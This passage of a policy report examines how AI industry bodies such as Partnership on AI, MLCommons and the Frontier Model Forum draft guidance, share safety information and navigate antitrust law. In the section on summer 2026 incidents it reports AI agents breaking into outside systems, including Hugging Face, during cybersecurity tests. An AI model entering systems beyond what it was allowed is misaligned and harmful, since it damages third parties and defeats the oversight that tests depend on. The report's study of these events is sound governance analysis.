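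The main choice of editor is between the body's staff and its members. Partnership on AI's staff led the drafting of *Responsible Practices for Synthetic Media*, which calls them the "primary arbiter" of the framework's language. A staff editor can produce a consistent text and refuse a company's edits, but companies help to pay the staff. For *Regulating Reality*, Leibowicz (2025) interviewed 13 people from organisations involved in the Partnership's work on synthetic media, along with 10 policymakers. One participant from civil society said the Partnership was "ultimately financially interested in Facebook being happy", but thought it had just enough distance from the company. Leibowicz ran the Partnership's media work, so some of the other interviewees may have softened their criticism.

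*AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes how MLCommons members volunteered to lead eight workstreams, while contractors made most of the business and infrastructure decisions. Volunteers bring current expertise and are likely to defend the result inside their own companies. But they also have other jobs, and some are writing tests for their employers' products.

Companies named in a launch announcement may do little of the writing. *Forming an AI Safety Working Group at MLC* (Kanter, 2023) listed ten companies among the first participants, including Anthropic and OpenAI. The version 1.0 paper lists no author affiliation with either company, although their employees may have contributed in other ways.

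### Gathering evidence

The Partnership gathered evidence mainly by talking to people. For a year, its staff met a steering committee and a working group every two weeks. They also held three meetings with a wider set of members, met organisations individually and consulted a group of synthetic media start-ups. More than 50 organisations took part. A group needs both private and joint meetings, because a company may admit a problem in private that it would hide from its rivals, but nobody else can question its account there.

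The Partnership deliberately limited policymakers' role in the drafting. Companies may speak more freely when no regulator is listening. But without an early conversation with officials, the finished text could conflict with a law they are already writing.

MLCommons combined discussion with a trial. Its group's four weekly meetings typically drew more than 100 participants in total. The group asked likely users what they needed. Companies that build products on other firms' models, for example, wanted to compare models and decide whether to add safety filters. The group then wrote 43,090 test prompts from templates and tried them on more than a dozen models. A trial costs more than a series of meetings, but it reveals faults that nobody would think of in a discussion.

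For version 1.0, MLCommons paid outside suppliers to write new prompts. It considered more than 25 candidates, invited six to submit full proposals and chose three. Six people scored the proposals, and a seventh, who did no scoring, managed the process. MLCommons' *AI Risk & Reliability Prompt EOI* set a deadline of 1 October 2024 for the work, which would have been hard to impose on volunteers.

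Volunteers still did some of the checking. Fifteen of them each judged whether 30 to 50 prompts, in four languages, were realistic. That makes at most 750 checks, and there were 24,000 prompts in English alone. MLCommons also analysed the prompts in other ways, but the volunteers' sample was small for a test that companies may use to choose a product.

### Drafting instructions that someone could break

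An editor can test each sentence of the draft guidance by asking whether anyone could show that a company had broken it. "Test for at least 15 days before release, and have the head of safety sign the results" is much easier to check than "test models thoroughly", which any company can claim to have followed.

The Partnership's framework has 20 practices, grouped by who should follow them: the builders of synthetic media tools, the people who create media with them, and the publishers and platforms that distribute it. Some are easy to check, such as the one that asks builders to publish a policy on the ethical use of their technology. Others are worded so loosely that a company that has done almost nothing could still say it follows them. For example, builders should "take steps to" develop technologies whose output experts can detect, and should "make best efforts" to embed signals that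 a file is synthetic. This wording may have been reasonable in early 2023, because nobody knew how to make such signals durable.

The AILuminate group needed more precise rules because people grading the same chatbot reply had to reach the same verdict. Under its rule on medical, legal, financial and election advice, a reply passes if it warns the user that the advice may be unreliable and suggests consulting a professional. Graders must ignore whether the advice is correct. They can apply this rule consistently, but a chatbot could recommend a dangerous dose and still pass because it added a disclaimer. Editors who make a rule easier to check should therefore make sure it still measures what users care about.

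### How the decision rule sets the result

Suppose six companies are deciding how long developers should test a model before release. The longest periods they will accept are 5, 10, 15, 20, 30 and 40 days. Each votes for any period up to its limit and against anything longer.

| Votes needed | Longest period that can pass |
| --- | --- |
| 6 of 6 | 5 days |
| 5 of 6 | 10 days |
| 4 of 6 | 15 days |

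The companies and their opinions are the same in every row, but the period is three times as long under a rule of four votes as under unanimity. If the limits are ranked from highest to lowest, the period under any rule is the limit whose rank equals the number of votes needed. When four votes are needed, that is the fourth-highest limit, 15 days.

Unanimity also makes recruiting new members risky. If a seventh company joins and will accept only three days, the unanimous result falls to three, whereas a rule of four votes in seven would keep the result at 15. As a body that requires unanimity grows, it can therefore only keep or weaken its text, unless the new members change somebody's mind.

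Most bodies try for agreement before they vote. The Green Software Foundation, an industry body that works on reducing software's carbon emissions, asks dissenters to use the words "I object". If its working groups can't settle an objection, they decide by a 66% majority, with one vote for each organisation. In a group of six, four votes would be enough to set the figure at 15 days. The possibility of a vote matters even if nobody calls one, because the company that wants five days knows it can't keep the figure there by holding out.

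The chair can also judge when there is enough agreement. The Open Group's *Guidance on Decision-Making*, written for a consortium that sets information technology standards, requires no quorum or fixed percentage. It recommends going ahead when there is significant support and few abstentions, and warns that a single one-hour call does not give everyone a fair chance to take part. This approach suits a group whose members attend irregularly, but it gives the chair a lot of power, so competitors with money at stake will usually want a fixed threshold.

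Neither of the two AI groups needed every organisation to approve each sentence. The Partnership's staff settled the wording, and each organisation then decided whether to support the result. No company had a veto, but the staff risked publishing a framework that nobody signed, and they probably softened it to avoid that. One industry participant told Leibowicz they were surprised by how hard it was for companies to reach even minimal agreement, and described people as defensive about their commercial interests.

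The AILuminate group made its design decisions by consensus but avoided some disputes by making parts of the benchmark optional. Ten of the benchmark's 12 categories of harmful content, including violent crime and privacy, are a minimum for every chatbot. Companies can switch off the other two, sexual content and specialised advice, where they aren't relevant. The benchmark also gives one of five grades, from Poor to Excellent, so the group had to decide where each grade began but did not have to agree on a single pass mark.

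### Tiers and recorded dissent

The six companies could use tiers in the same way, with a basic level of 5 days of testing, a standard level of 15 and an advanced level of 30. To compare the options, suppose each company does exactly the amount of testing required by the highest level it accepts, and none if it rejects the guidance altogether.

| Guidance | Days of testing at each company | Total | Least careful company |
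| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 days, agreed unanimously | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 30 | 5 |
| 15 days, passed by four votes | 0, 0, 15, 15, 15, 15 | 60 | 0 |
| Tiers of 5, 15 and 30 days | 5, 5, 15, 15, 30, 30 | 100 | 5 |

The example assumes that companies that reject the guidance do no testing, which is harsh, since most would do some anyway. But it shows that stricter guidance is not always safer. If the main danger comes from the least careful developer, five days of testing by every company may reduce risk more than 15 days by four. Tiers do best on both counts here because willing companies do more testing and reluctant ones still accept the guidance.

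Tiers have drawbacks, though. A company at the basic level can advertise that it follows the guidance, and customers may not ask which level it means. A legislature that wants to avoid a fight may copy the lowest tier into law. The company that would have accepted 10 days can also use the lower tier to justify stopping at five. The body can limit these problems by requiring every member to publish its tier and setting a date for raising the lowest one.

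With recorded dissent, the group publishes one recommendation of 15 days and lists the companies that objected, with their reasons. Under an early version of W3C's rules (W3C, 2001), the chair decided when to settle an issue despite dissent, and a dissenter could ask for a formal objection to be reported at later stages of review. By recording dissent, a group lets readers see how much agreement there was and examine the reasons for objecting. If the company that wanted five days claims that longer tests find nothing new, another member may have data that show otherwise.

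A published objection, however, gives a company a respectable excuse for ignoring the recommendation. Some companies will also push for vague wording to avoid being named as the one that asked for less testing. Tiers are probably the better choice when members disagree about how much they have the resources to do, and recorded dissent is probably better when they disagree about the facts.

### Asking outsiders to comment

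A group can ask outsiders to comment on a nearly finished text or on an early version. A complete document is easier to criticise, but an early version is easier to change. If the group releases an early version, somebody may use it before it is ready.

MLCommons dealt with this danger by stating that nobody should use version 0.5 to assess the safety of an AI system. It withheld the names of the models it had tested, so no company's reputation depended on an unfinished test. It also asked for comments on five subjects, including which harms to cover first and how to grade the models. Specific questions usually get more useful answers than a general invitation to comment.

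The group then has to answer the comments it receives. Under the W3C rules of 2001, an issue counted as formally addressed only when the chair could show that the person who raised it had received an answer. The answer had to state the group's decision and ask whether this settled the objection. At half an hour each, 200 comments would take 100 hours, so a small group may need to answer similar comments together. It should still publish what it changed and what it rejected.

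Members can also look for faults in their own work. The AILuminate team listed the problems in version 0.5 that might give people a false sense of safety, along with any fixes it had adopted. More than 100 researchers and engineers then worked on these problems for version 1.0, according to *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025). The list later formed the basis of a method for assessing other benchmarks.

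### Publication

Written guidance should normally be public, but a test loses its value if developers can train their models on the answers. MLCommons released every prompt in version 0.5 of its test. For version 1.0, it created 12,000 secret prompts for official grading and 12,000 for practice, and made a tenth of the practice set public. Outsiders can see what kind of prompts the test contains, but they have to trust MLCommons about the rest.

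The Partnership launched its framework with ten supporters: Adobe, the BBC, Bumble, CBC/Radio-Canada, D-ID, OpenAI, Respeecher, Synthesia, TikTok and WITNESS, a human rights group. Meta and Microsoft joined in June 2023, and the total eventually reached 18. Supporters agreed to take part in meetings and contribute a yearly case study on how they had applied the framework, but the Partnership did not audit them.

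A published document should also include a page that lists who drafted it, the rule they used to approve it and the main changes they made after comments. The Frontier Model Forum's publications list gives only titles and dates for its technical reports, so a reader can't tell from it whether a recommendation was a compromise among the member companies or something they all already did.

### What the framework's supporters report doing

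The Partnership couldn't force anyone to follow the framework, so it required a public report instead. In *From Principles to Practices*, Leibowicz and Cardona (2024) hoped the reports would help civil society hold the framework's supporters to account.

In their case studies, 13 of the 18 supporters mostly describe their own products or editorial decisions. The other five, civil society groups and Stanford researchers, analyse problems such as an undisclosed AI-made video of South Africa's flag burning, which a political party distributed before the 2024 election.

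The BBC used AI to replace people's faces in a documentary about Alcoholics Anonymous. The narrator explained this at the start, and a caption appeared whenever an altered face was on screen. CBC News considered using AI to conceal a source's identity but decided against it, partly because its audience was not yet familiar enough with the technology. Both decisions seem reasonable, and both are compatible with the framework, so an outsider can infer little about what an organisation will do from its support for the framework.

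Synthesia, which makes AI video software, reported that it checks for harmful content when a customer creates a video, before it can reach a social network. Meta began labeling posts "Made with AI" in May 2024, but found that the label was appearing on photographs with only minor edits. It changed the wording to "AI info", according to Partnership on AI's summary of the case.

Meta's trouble also exposed a gap in the framework. Under it, creators should disclose synthetic elements, especially when not knowing about them would change how people see the content, but it has no threshold for deciding when that is the case. After the second round of cases, Partnership on AI's *Towards Responsible AI Content* recommended a better definition of a "material" use of AI. It suggested that altering a video to make someone appear to say something they never said would count, but colour correction usually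 would not.

The case studies are weaker as evidence of good behaviour. The supporters wrote them, and the open template for the first round let each one choose between a general policy and a single difficult decision. Few companies will choose to write about their worst failure. Leibowicz and Cardona praised OpenAI for explaining a change of course, but they also wanted civil society groups to be able to press the companies for more detail. Partnership on AI's *Safeguarding Trust and Dignity in the Age of AI-Generated Media* (2025) credits the exercise with benefits such as helping a dating app to authenticate its users' profiles, but acknowledges that its themes and recommendations come from a limited sample. Judging whether the framework changed practice overall requires other evidence.

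Supporters also seem to have stopped writing the yearly reports after one each. The Partnership's list contains a single case from every supporter, including the ten that joined at the launch in 2023. Leibowicz and Cardona wrote that the cases took enormous effort and expressed interest in shorter formats. A one-page form might work better, with each supporter stating every year what it had changed, which recommendation it had not followed and why.

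### Revision

The Partnership promised to revise the framework every year. In 2024 Leibowicz and Cardona listed six likely changes, including advice on the likenesses of dead people and a clearer threshold for when media is "synthetic enough" to need a label. When it published the last cases, the Partnership said it would add their lessons to the framework "in the coming months". It published a separate set of recommendations in June 2025, but the framework's web page still had no mention of a new edition in August 2026.

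A company that wants to follow the Partnership's current advice now has to combine the framework's 2023 text with recommendations from 2024 and 2025. The latest recommendations include a quarterly review by companies of their own synthetic media policies. The Partnership does have reasons to leave the framework unchanged. It compares the framework to a constitution, and general principles need fewer changes than detailed rules. A revision would also reopen arguments among 18 organisations.

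MLCommons has done better so far. It released a version of AILuminate with French prompts two months after version 1.0, as insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases AILuminate LLM v1.1 with French Language Capabilities* (2025) reported. By May 2026, MLCommons' *AI Risk & Reliability* listed workstreams on AI agents, security and systems that handle images or sound as well as text. But adding a language is easier than changing a rule that a powerful member likes, so new versions alone don't prove that a group is willing to correct itself. Its handling of the rule on disclaimers would be a good test of that.

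Before it publishes, a group can prepare for revisions by naming someone to collect reports of errors, setting the date of the first review, and deciding what kind of event would bring that date forward. It also needs money for revisions, because funders and volunteers often lose interest after the launch.

### Signs that a group is failing

Outsiders can check for most of these signs with a few documents and one or two telephone calls:

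- There is no end date. MLCommons' group has none on its web page, but it keeps releasing work, so this is only a warning. It is more serious if the chair can't name the next document and when it is due.
- The guidance contains principles but no actions. Look at the verbs. If most of them are "support", "consider" and "strive", and few are "test", "publish" or "report", members can endorse the text without doing anything new.
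- Nobody has named the users. "Industry" and "stakeholders" are too vague. The group should be able to describe a particular person, such as a hospital's head of purchasing, and the decision that the guidance will help that person make.
- The group has not revised its work since publication. Compare the date on the current version with any promise of regular reviews, and ask for the list of known errors. A group that has no such list probably hasn't asked anyone who uses the document.

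## Exchanging safety information between competitors

Some of what members learn is too dangerous to publish as guidance. If a developer finds a request that gets its chatbot to explain how to grow a pathogen, other developers need to know, because the same request may work on their models. A public warning would also reveal the request to anyone who wants to grow a pathogen. A cross-sector AI body can give competitors a private channel for such warnings, but it has to keep them confidential and keep members off subjects that competitors may not lawfully discuss.

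### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

In March 2025 all the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement to share safety information. Their experts and lawyers had spent about a year working out its scope and legal protections. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three categories:

- Vulnerabilities are flaws that undermine a model's safety or security. Examples include jailbreaks and data poisoning, in which someone plants harmful material in the data used to train a model.
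- Threats are attempts to break into a model or manipulate it. Members can share who may be responsible and how they operate.
- Capabilities of concern are things a model can do that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping to make biological weapons, attacking computer networks or acting without human direction.

The third category is the most commercially awkward to share. If a company reports that its unreleased model can carry out a long cyberattack, rivals also learn how advanced the model is. The company therefore has the most reason to keep quiet before release, when a warning would give others the most time to prepare.

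The Forum had already tried a simpler approach, arranging for researchers at other member companies to hear about jailbreaks that Anthropic was publishing and about OpenAI's threat reports.

So far, only the Frontier Model Forum's six members take part in the exchange, and each had to meet the Forum's admission criteria. In February 2026, the Forum's *Progress Update* announced a plan to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier developers. The Forum also wants to open channels to governments and others where they are needed. A bank or hospital that uses a member's model is not yet included, although attackers may try a new jailbreak on its chatbot first.

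According to the progress report, members have exchanged information in all three categories, including collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum has also used the exchange to write guidance and build test data on "dual-use" requests, which can have an innocent or a harmful purpose. For example, either a doctor or a poisoner might ask about a toxin.

The agreement restricts how recipients can use the information. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, such as improving safeguards, testing models and training them to close a known safety gap. A company may use a competitor's warning to fix its own model, but not to win that competitor's customers. This is hard to enforce because an engineer who learns that a competitor's model becomes unreliable in long conversations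 will still know it when planning the next product.

Outsiders can check very little of this. The Forum has not published how many warnings companies shared, how soon they shared them, or any example of a resulting fix. It says that the exchange led to "concrete safety and security improvements", but no independent auditor has confirmed this. One company may supply most of the warnings, and a company may have withheld its worst discovery. Meserole told Congress in June 2026 that the Forum had successfully set up the exchange, but his statement repeated the Forum's own account.

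The Forum has good reason to keep jailbreaks secret, but that reason does not extend to summary statistics. It could publish the number of warnings in each category, the typical delay between discovery and sharing, and how many recipients confirmed a fix. There is a precedent in aviation, where NASA runs a confidential reporting system for American pilots, controllers and other aviation workers, and publishes their reports after removing identifying details.

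### Sharing, reporting and responding

The Forum's May 2026 brief distinguishes information sharing from incident reporting and incident response. If an intruder steals an employee's password and switches off a model's safeguards, the company has to do all three.

| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Purpose | Help others prevent the same problem | Let an authority oversee safety | Contain the damage and recover |
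| Timing | Continuous, ideally before any harm | After a defined event, by a deadline | As soon as the company finds the problem |
| Who takes part | Developers, researchers and governments, in all directions | The company and an authority | The company's own teams, with outside help |
| Duty | Usually voluntary | Usually a legal duty | Mainly the affected company's job |
| In the example | Tell other developers how the intruder got in | Notify the regulator | Lock the intruder out and restore the safeguards |

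A body that confuses these jobs can do all of them badly. If telling other members about a near miss creates a legal duty to report it, a company's lawyers will advise it to share less. The Frontier Model Forum therefore recommends keeping voluntary sharing separate from mandatory reporting. It also wants precise definitions of a reportable incident and deadlines that allow time for a thorough analysis.

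This is sensible advice, but it also suits the companies that would have to report. A narrow definition means fewer reports, and a long deadline can leave the authorities uninformed while harm spreads. European cybersecurity law avoids much of the deadline problem by requiring an early warning within 24 hours, then a fuller notification, and a final report about a month after that. A body could adopt similar stages, and it should tell members in writing that warning other companies does not replace a report required by law or under the Standards Authority for Frontier AI's planned rules.

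### The incidents of summer 2026

Several incidents in the summer of 2026 should have been a good test of the exchange. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. The evaluator METR investigated the break-in in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Anthropic then disclosed four cases in which its models had entered outside systems during tests, and examined these cases in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). CNN reported another case in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026). All three developers belong to the Forum, and the incidents fit its category of "capabilities of concern".

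There is no public evidence that members used the agreement. In September, the Frontier Model Forum's publications list had nothing on the incidents, and its brief on security practices for AI agents dated from 3 June, before the Hugging Face break-in. This is weak evidence that the agreement went unused, since members might have exchanged many confidential warnings without publishing anything.

The timing of other companies' disclosures is also weak evidence that a private warning prompted them. These companies disclosed similar failures within weeks of the first break-in, but news of an attack on a well-known platform would also have given them reason to check their own tests. The Forum could resolve this by publishing the date of its first warning to members, if it sent one.

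Even a prompt warning to members would have missed Hugging Face, which is not a member. A body whose members test agents that can attack computers needs emergency contacts at the companies whose systems those agents might reach.

### What competition law allows

Competitors who meet in private to discuss products can break the law even if their purpose is safety. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A company can face a criminal fine of up to $100 million, and customers can sue for three times their losses.

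Courts condemn a few kinds of agreement, such as price-fixing, without examining their effects in detail. They judge most others under the "rule of reason". The claimant must first show that the agreement substantially harms competition. The companies can then show that it also helps competition, for example by making a better product possible. If they do, the claimant can still win by showing that the companies could have achieved the same benefit with less harm to competition.

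An exchange of jailbreaks should easily pass this test. Each company still sets its own prices and decides what to build and when to release it, and customers get safer products. In 2014 the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission, which share antitrust enforcement, said that properly designed exchanges of technical information about cyber threats were unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. A 2015 law exempted companies that share signs of cyberattacks for defensive purposes, but the law was temporary and Congress has had to extend it, so lawyers need to check that it is still in force. A warning about a model's ability to provide information on pathogens probably falls outside the exemption.

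A safety purpose does not make every agreement between competitors legal. The National Society of Professional Engineers forbade its members to bid against one another on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The US Supreme Court rejected this argument in 1978 because courts applying the rule of reason consider how an agreement affects competition, not whether competition is good for the public. AI companies therefore can't count on a court to weigh a lower risk of catastrophe against a loss of competition.

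The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives some protection to joint research, joint production and the development of standards. Courts must judge the activities it covers under the rule of reason. If the partners also notify the Department of Justice and the FTC within 90 days of signing, a successful claimant can recover its actual losses instead of three times that amount.

The act suits a jointly run test laboratory. It does not cover exchanges about prices, costs or marketing unless the joint work reasonably requires them, and it generally excludes promises to restrict a member's other research. It protects an organisation that develops standards but not the companies that take part in developing them. An AI body's registration may therefore not cover its members.

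In the European Union, Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids agreements that restrict competition, unless their benefits meet four conditions. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors explain how it applies the rule:

- Joint research can qualify for an automatic exemption if the competitors' combined market share is no more than 25%. The six Forum members would probably exceed this in some markets and would then need to assess the project individually.
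- Competitors can usually agree on a technical standard if anyone affected can take part, the procedure is transparent, nobody has to comply, and outsiders can use the standard on fair terms.
- The risk in exchanging information depends on what it reveals. Technical details of an attack are much safer to share than future prices or production plans.

In Europe, a company can breach competition law just by listening to a rival. If a rival reveals its future prices at a meeting, the authorities may presume that every company that heard them took them into account, unless it clearly objected.

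### The usual safeguards

Suppose a developer finds a serious jailbreak in a model it plans to launch in March. Other companies need the wording of the attack, the kinds of model it works on and a possible fix, but not the launch date, the names of the customers testing the model or the cost of the fix. The industry body's staff can remove those commercial details before passing on the warning, and can often conceal which company sent it.

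A competition lawyer should approve each meeting's agenda in advance, attend the meeting and have the authority to stop the discussion. Minutes should record who came and what they discussed. If a member starts to talk about prices, customers or launch dates, the others should object at once and leave if the member continues, and the minutes should record that they did. The same limits on topics have to apply at dinner afterwards, even though no lawyer is present.

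Warnings should go only to people who repair or test models, not to those who set prices or plan launches. At a small developer, the same people may do both kinds of work, so the industry body might send a shorter warning or use an outside specialist. The body should also record who opened each warning, in case a company later needs to show that its sales staff never saw it.

Launch dates are the hardest subject to avoid, because a company may reasonably want to know whether its competitors will repair a flaw before releasing a new model. The body can set the same repair deadline for every company, such as 30 days before the finder publishes the flaw. Each company can then plan its repair without telling the others its schedule.

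Safeguards also cause delay. If a lawyer must approve every sentence, a warning about an attack already under way may arrive too late. It is better to agree in advance on a standard form with only technical fields, and let engineers send it immediately in an emergency. The Frontier Model Forum says it designed its legal and technical arrangements to comply with antitrust law, but it has not published the rules for its meetings, so other bodies can't copy them and outsiders can't judge whether they are strict enough.

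### Pooling information about copied models

In adversarial distillation, a company puts many questions to another company's model and trains its own model on the answers, against the terms of service. The Frontier Model Forum published a brief on the subject in February 2026. In April, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three companies had begun sharing information through the Forum to detect adversarial distillation by Chinese competitors.

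It isn't clear how openly they did so. Bloomberg attributed the news to people familiar with the matter. In *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, called it an announcement and wrote that the companies would also report copying attempts publicly. The Forum's own news list has no entry for April.

Pooling records can make copying easier to detect. Suppose each company investigates any payment source linked to more than 50 accounts. Someone with 120 accounts spread evenly across three companies has only 40 at each and escapes notice. If the companies compare their records, they see all 120. They may also see a university that bought 120 accounts for its students, so the data alone can't prove copying.

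The companies have an obvious commercial motive, because a cheaper copy could take their customers. There is also a safety argument, because a copy may acquire some of the original's dangerous abilities without its safeguards, and the same detection methods can find people who use many accounts to plan an attack. FDD treats the matter mainly as industrial espionage, while Bloomberg describes competitors trying to gain an edge in the AI race. Pooling this information probably serves both purposes, but it looks more commercial than the Forum's other known exchanges.

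One way to test the companies' motives is to see whether they also share information about copiers who don't compete with them but might remove safeguards. The agreement's category of threats covers unauthorised access, which includes breaking into a model through stolen accounts. But a paying customer who saves the model's answers and trains on them may only be breaking a contract.

The legal risk grows if the companies move from sharing evidence to jointly punishing suspects. In the 1930s American dress designers jointly refused to supply shops that sold copies of their designs. In 1941 the Supreme Court upheld an order against the boycott, and held that the boycott would have been illegal even if the copying was too. AI developers should therefore share the signs of copying but decide separately whether to close an account, and each should let the customer appeal.

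### Agreements to delay or limit models

An agreement between companies not to build a more capable model is much harder to reconcile with competition law than a warning about a jailbreak, because only the agreement limits how they compete.

In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI all called for slower development after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a warning about the danger to humanity (Huamani and Chan, 2026, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*). Altman suggested in an interview that a coordinated plan might come soon (Oreskovic, 2026, *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*). Amodei asked for an exemption from the usual antitrust rules so that rivals could slow down together.

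Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, responded within days that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek both new regulation and an antitrust exemption (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He feared that the combination would protect established companies from new rivals. Ferguson was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic, but Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* suggests that others in the administration shared his suspicion.

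AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports a subsequent lawsuit that accuses the four companies of coordinating to slow AI development, possibly at the expense of paying subscribers. SpaceXAI does not belong to the Frontier Model Forum, so the alleged agreement extends beyond the Forum's members. The suit shows that companies can be sued before they have publicly signed anything.

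#### The proposal for capability limits

On 30 November Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed that AI companies limit how far AI may exceed human ability and raise the limits over time. Before passing each limit, a company would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards. Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, called the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That criticism is fair if each company can judge its own safeguards, but too harsh if companies would really have to stop when they lacked sufficient ones.

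Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested perplexity as the yardstick. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text. If it gives the correct piece a probability *p*, its loss on that piece is −ln *p*, and its perplexity is *e* raised to the average loss. A model that always gives the correct piece a probability of 1/8 has a loss of about 2.08 and a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. A better model has a lower perplexity, so a limit would be a figure that companies promised not to go below. They would need to measure it on the same text, since some text is easier to predict.

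Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures. But he pointed out that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good results. He warned that a limit on loss would encourage companies to get more out of that stage, which has alignment problems of its own. Companies could also use the delay to find better ways to train models.

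A company can make its models much more capable without improving their pretraining loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated that among reasoning models anyone can download, those with the same perplexity improved 52% as fast as the best models did (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same held for the leading companies, a limit on perplexity would slow progress by only about half. The reduction could be smaller, because companies unable to improve pretraining would put more effort into other improvements.

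Loss could still be a useful warning sign alongside other measures. Publishing it puts a company at a commercial disadvantage because it shows competitors where the company stands, as Pachocki acknowledged in a passage quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Both OpenAI and Anthropic accepted this disadvantage, which is better evidence of their willingness to cooperate than the September statements were.

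#### Whether such a limit would be legal

Kaplan says that under Pachocki's plan, companies could "individually" adopt common limits. A company can legally slow down on its own for any reason, and rivals can even adopt the same limit if each decides independently. But if they seek assurances from one another first, a court may find that they have made an agreement. The FTC has also taken action against companies for using public statements to invite rivals to collude, so publishing a proposal does not make it legally safe.

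| Arrangement | What each company still decides alone | Likely position under American antitrust law |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sharing jailbreaks | Its products, prices and releases | Low risk with the usual safeguards |
| Developing a common measure of capability | Whether to set a limit, and where | Low risk if companies are free to ignore it |
| Announcing separate limits | Its own limit and when to change it | Lawful if truly independent, but private assurances may suggest an agreement |
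| Agreeing on a limit that binds everyone | Little about how fast its models improve | High risk, even if the motive is safety |
| Following a limit set by law | How to comply | No agreement between companies is necessary |

Two antitrust cases against car makers are discouraging precedents. In 1969 the US Department of Justice accused car makers of conspiring to delay pollution controls, and they settled the case. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they had agreed with Daimler not to clean diesel emissions better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine by revealing the cartel. AI companies would be holding back a possible danger rather than a safety improvement. But a more capable model may also be better at finding security flaws or diagnosing disease, so a court might not find the difference so clear.

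Legal opinion is mostly against a special exemption. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked antitrust experts whether agreements to slow AI should get one. The most common answer was that existing law is adequate but official guidance would help. One expert warned that industries had often used safety as a cover for standards that harmed competition. At least one would accept an exemption, because explicit coordination without one could lead down a slippery slope. The Chamber, a business lobby, chose the experts, but their answers do not all support the companies that asked for an exemption.

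Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also argues that existing law gives companies more room to work together than the debate suggests. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, go further and call the request for an exemption a ruse.

Several of the Chamber's experts recommend guidance, which could take the form of a business review letter. In such a letter, the Department of Justice states whether it currently intends to challenge a planned agreement. In 2014 it issued a favourable one for an online platform on which companies would share information about cyberattacks. An AI body could request a letter covering a common measure, a shared test of safeguards and a narrowly defined pause. The answer would show how much cooperation the government would allow. However, a favourable letter would not stop customers from suing, which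 is a serious weakness because a lawsuit is already under way.

Legislation would solve more of the problem. If Congress or a regulator set the limit, companies would not have to agree on one among themselves, and developers outside the body would have to follow it too. American law generally protects companies that lobby together for such a rule, even if it would hurt their competitors. In the meantime, a body can develop the measure and publish the results, but its members should decide separately when to stop.

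## Getting members to follow what the body recommends

A cross-sector AI body has six ways to get members to comply with a safety agreement they have signed, listed here from weakest to strongest.

| Means | What a member must do | What happens if it doesn't |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Publication alone | Nothing | Nothing |
| Signed pledge | Put its name to the guidance | Embarrassment, if anyone notices |
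| Admission conditions | Meet a standard before it joins | The body turns it away |
| Public reporting | Publish what it did, in a set form | Customers, journalists and investors can see the gap |
| Outside audit | Let someone else check | The auditor reports the failure |
| Penalty or expulsion | Comply | It pays a fine or loses its membership |

The penalty needed to deter cheating depends on how often inspectors catch it. In the free-riding example, each firm saved 7 by not adopting a safeguard. If inspectors catch one cheat in four, the penalty must exceed 28 to make cheating unprofitable, but if they catch half, it only has to exceed 14. Since a company can leave to escape a very large penalty, a voluntary body will often gain more from better inspection than from harsher punishment.

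### Publication, pledges and public reports

Some bodies only publish advice and hope that companies follow it. The AI Security Institute, Britain's testing body for advanced AI, offers developers its expertise in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) and states that it is not seeking to mandate requirements.

Advice that nobody enforces can still matter in court. In 1932 an American appeals court held the owners of two tugboats liable for barges lost in a storm, because the tugs had no working radios to pick up the weather forecast. Few tugs carried radios, but the judges decided that a whole industry could be careless. Someone suing an AI developer could likewise use published guidance to show that a precaution was known and practical.

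A signed pledge adds a promise that people can quote back at the company. In the United States it may also create some legal risk, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can treat a company's false statement about its own conduct as a deceptive practice. The FTC has acted against firms that falsely claimed to follow a transatlantic data-protection scheme. But the promise has to be specific enough for someone to prove that the company broke it.

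Admission conditions can make a company change before it receives any benefit, but they lose their influence if the body has no schedule for rechecking members, as is the case at the Frontier Model Forum.

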